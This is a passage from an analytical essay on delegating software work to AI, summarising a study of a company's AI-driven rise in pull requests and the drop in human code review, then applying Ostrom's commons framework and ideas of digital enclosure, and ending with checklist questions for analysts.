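In a company, unlike a volunteer project, managers can tell people to delegate work to AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within 12 months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline of 21.2.

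AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers in the same months as a control. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

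The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a review containing a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes also fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the counts changed much more than the percentages. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, roughly five times as many went unmerged, although some may still have been open when the data ended. Roughly nine times as many had no human review. A steady merge rate also means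 less if reviewers have become more lenient, and the reversal rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed.

The study shows that individual gains in output put pressure on a shared pool of reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but that doesn't show that reviewers worked twice as hard, because the figure includes pull requests that only an AI system reviewed. The number reviewed by a person rose about 1.6-fold per reviewer, and much of that increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month.

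The company may therefore have saved reviewers' time by accepting less human review. This may do little harm if AI reviewers catch the same faults. Otherwise, it will harm customers and the developers who later have to repair code that few people understand. He and colleagues didn't measure defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain, so their study can't show how large the shared harm was or who bore it.

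The table compares this company with the hypothetical volunteer project. He and colleagues don't use the IAD framework, and the comparison applies both approaches.

| Question | Volunteer project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose to delegate? | Each contributor, perhaps to impress an employer | An executive set the goal; developers decided when and how much to use AI |
| Who gains? | The contributor, and users if the change is useful | The company, and perhaps developers whose output looks better |
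| Who bears the cost? | Maintainers, and newcomers if the project restricts contributions | Reviewers, and possibly customers and later developers |
| Who could refuse? | Maintainers can reject a change, but someone must first decide what to do with it | Some developers never used the recorded tools; the consequences for them are unknown |

Output changed little when the executive announced the goal and rose mainly as individual developers adopted AI and used it more, so an order from above doesn't fully explain the increase. In the main analysis, 113 of 564 developers never adopted either of the two recorded tools, which suggests that they could refuse, though some may have used other AI tools. Refusing may be riskier at other companies. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to reports that He and colleagues cite.

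Ostrom's categories describe the executive's authority and each developer's choices fairly well. Political ecologists would also ask why doubling the number of pull requests seemed a sensible goal. He and colleagues note that such mandates rely on industry leaders' public promises of large gains, which are a discourse in Clement's sense. The measure also excludes reviewing. A developer who spends an afternoon finding a serious fault in a colleague's code adds nothing to the count, and may reduce it by preventing a merge. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well. Knowing whether anyone at the company proposed such a target in 2025 would help show who controlled the agenda.

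### Digital enclosure

Enclosure originally meant turning common land into private property. *Digital Enclosures and Commons Solutions* (Coco, 2024), a conference presentation that was not peer-reviewed, describes how critical scholars apply the idea to states' and companies' growing control of digital life. Some of them have turned to Ostrom's work for a remedy, because digital services also suffer from free-riding, congestion and pollution.

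Coco points out a difficulty with this remedy, which is that digital data is a club good, like a toll road, rather than a common-pool resource. One person's use leaves the data intact for others, but its holder can exclude people. Coco still thinks a political-ecological extension of Ostrom's work can help people govern data as a commons, and gives the example of Superset, an initiative that combines blockchain-related technology with existing regulation.

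The classification depends on the data and on the technology around it. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of barbed wire, which made it practical to privatise land in the American West. A login page can do something similar for a database. A text archive that anyone may copy is closer to a public good.

A further objection from political ecology is that calling data a commons can hide who owns the means of using it. Anyone may be free to copy a public archive of programming answers, for example, but only organisations with a great deal of computing power can train a leading AI model on it. Equal access to the text therefore doesn't give people equal power to profit from it. If programmers then ask the model questions instead of posting them publicly, the new exchanges may remain with the company that runs the model. The archive would still be open, but its owner and volunteers would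 have less influence over how people get answers.

An analyst should therefore examine who owns the computers, models and usage records separately from who has the right to read the data. The company hasn't necessarily harmed the archive's readers, who may get better answers from the model.

### Questions to add to the checklist

These questions combine the political ecologists' concerns with Ostrom's rule types. For AI delegation, an analyst should ask:

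- Who proposed delegating the task, who approved it, and who could have stopped it?
- Who chose the measure of success, and whose work does it leave out?
- Who pays in time, money or risk, including people who have no position in the action situation?
- What happens to someone who refuses to delegate, or refuses to check delegated work?
- Which words do people use for the problem, and which remedies do those words make seem natural?
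- Which remedies have similar communities adopted that nobody has proposed here, and did anyone try to propose them?
- Who owns the computers, models and records that others need, and can the owner change the terms or withdraw access?
- Does the new rule make the people who wrote it harder to challenge or replace?
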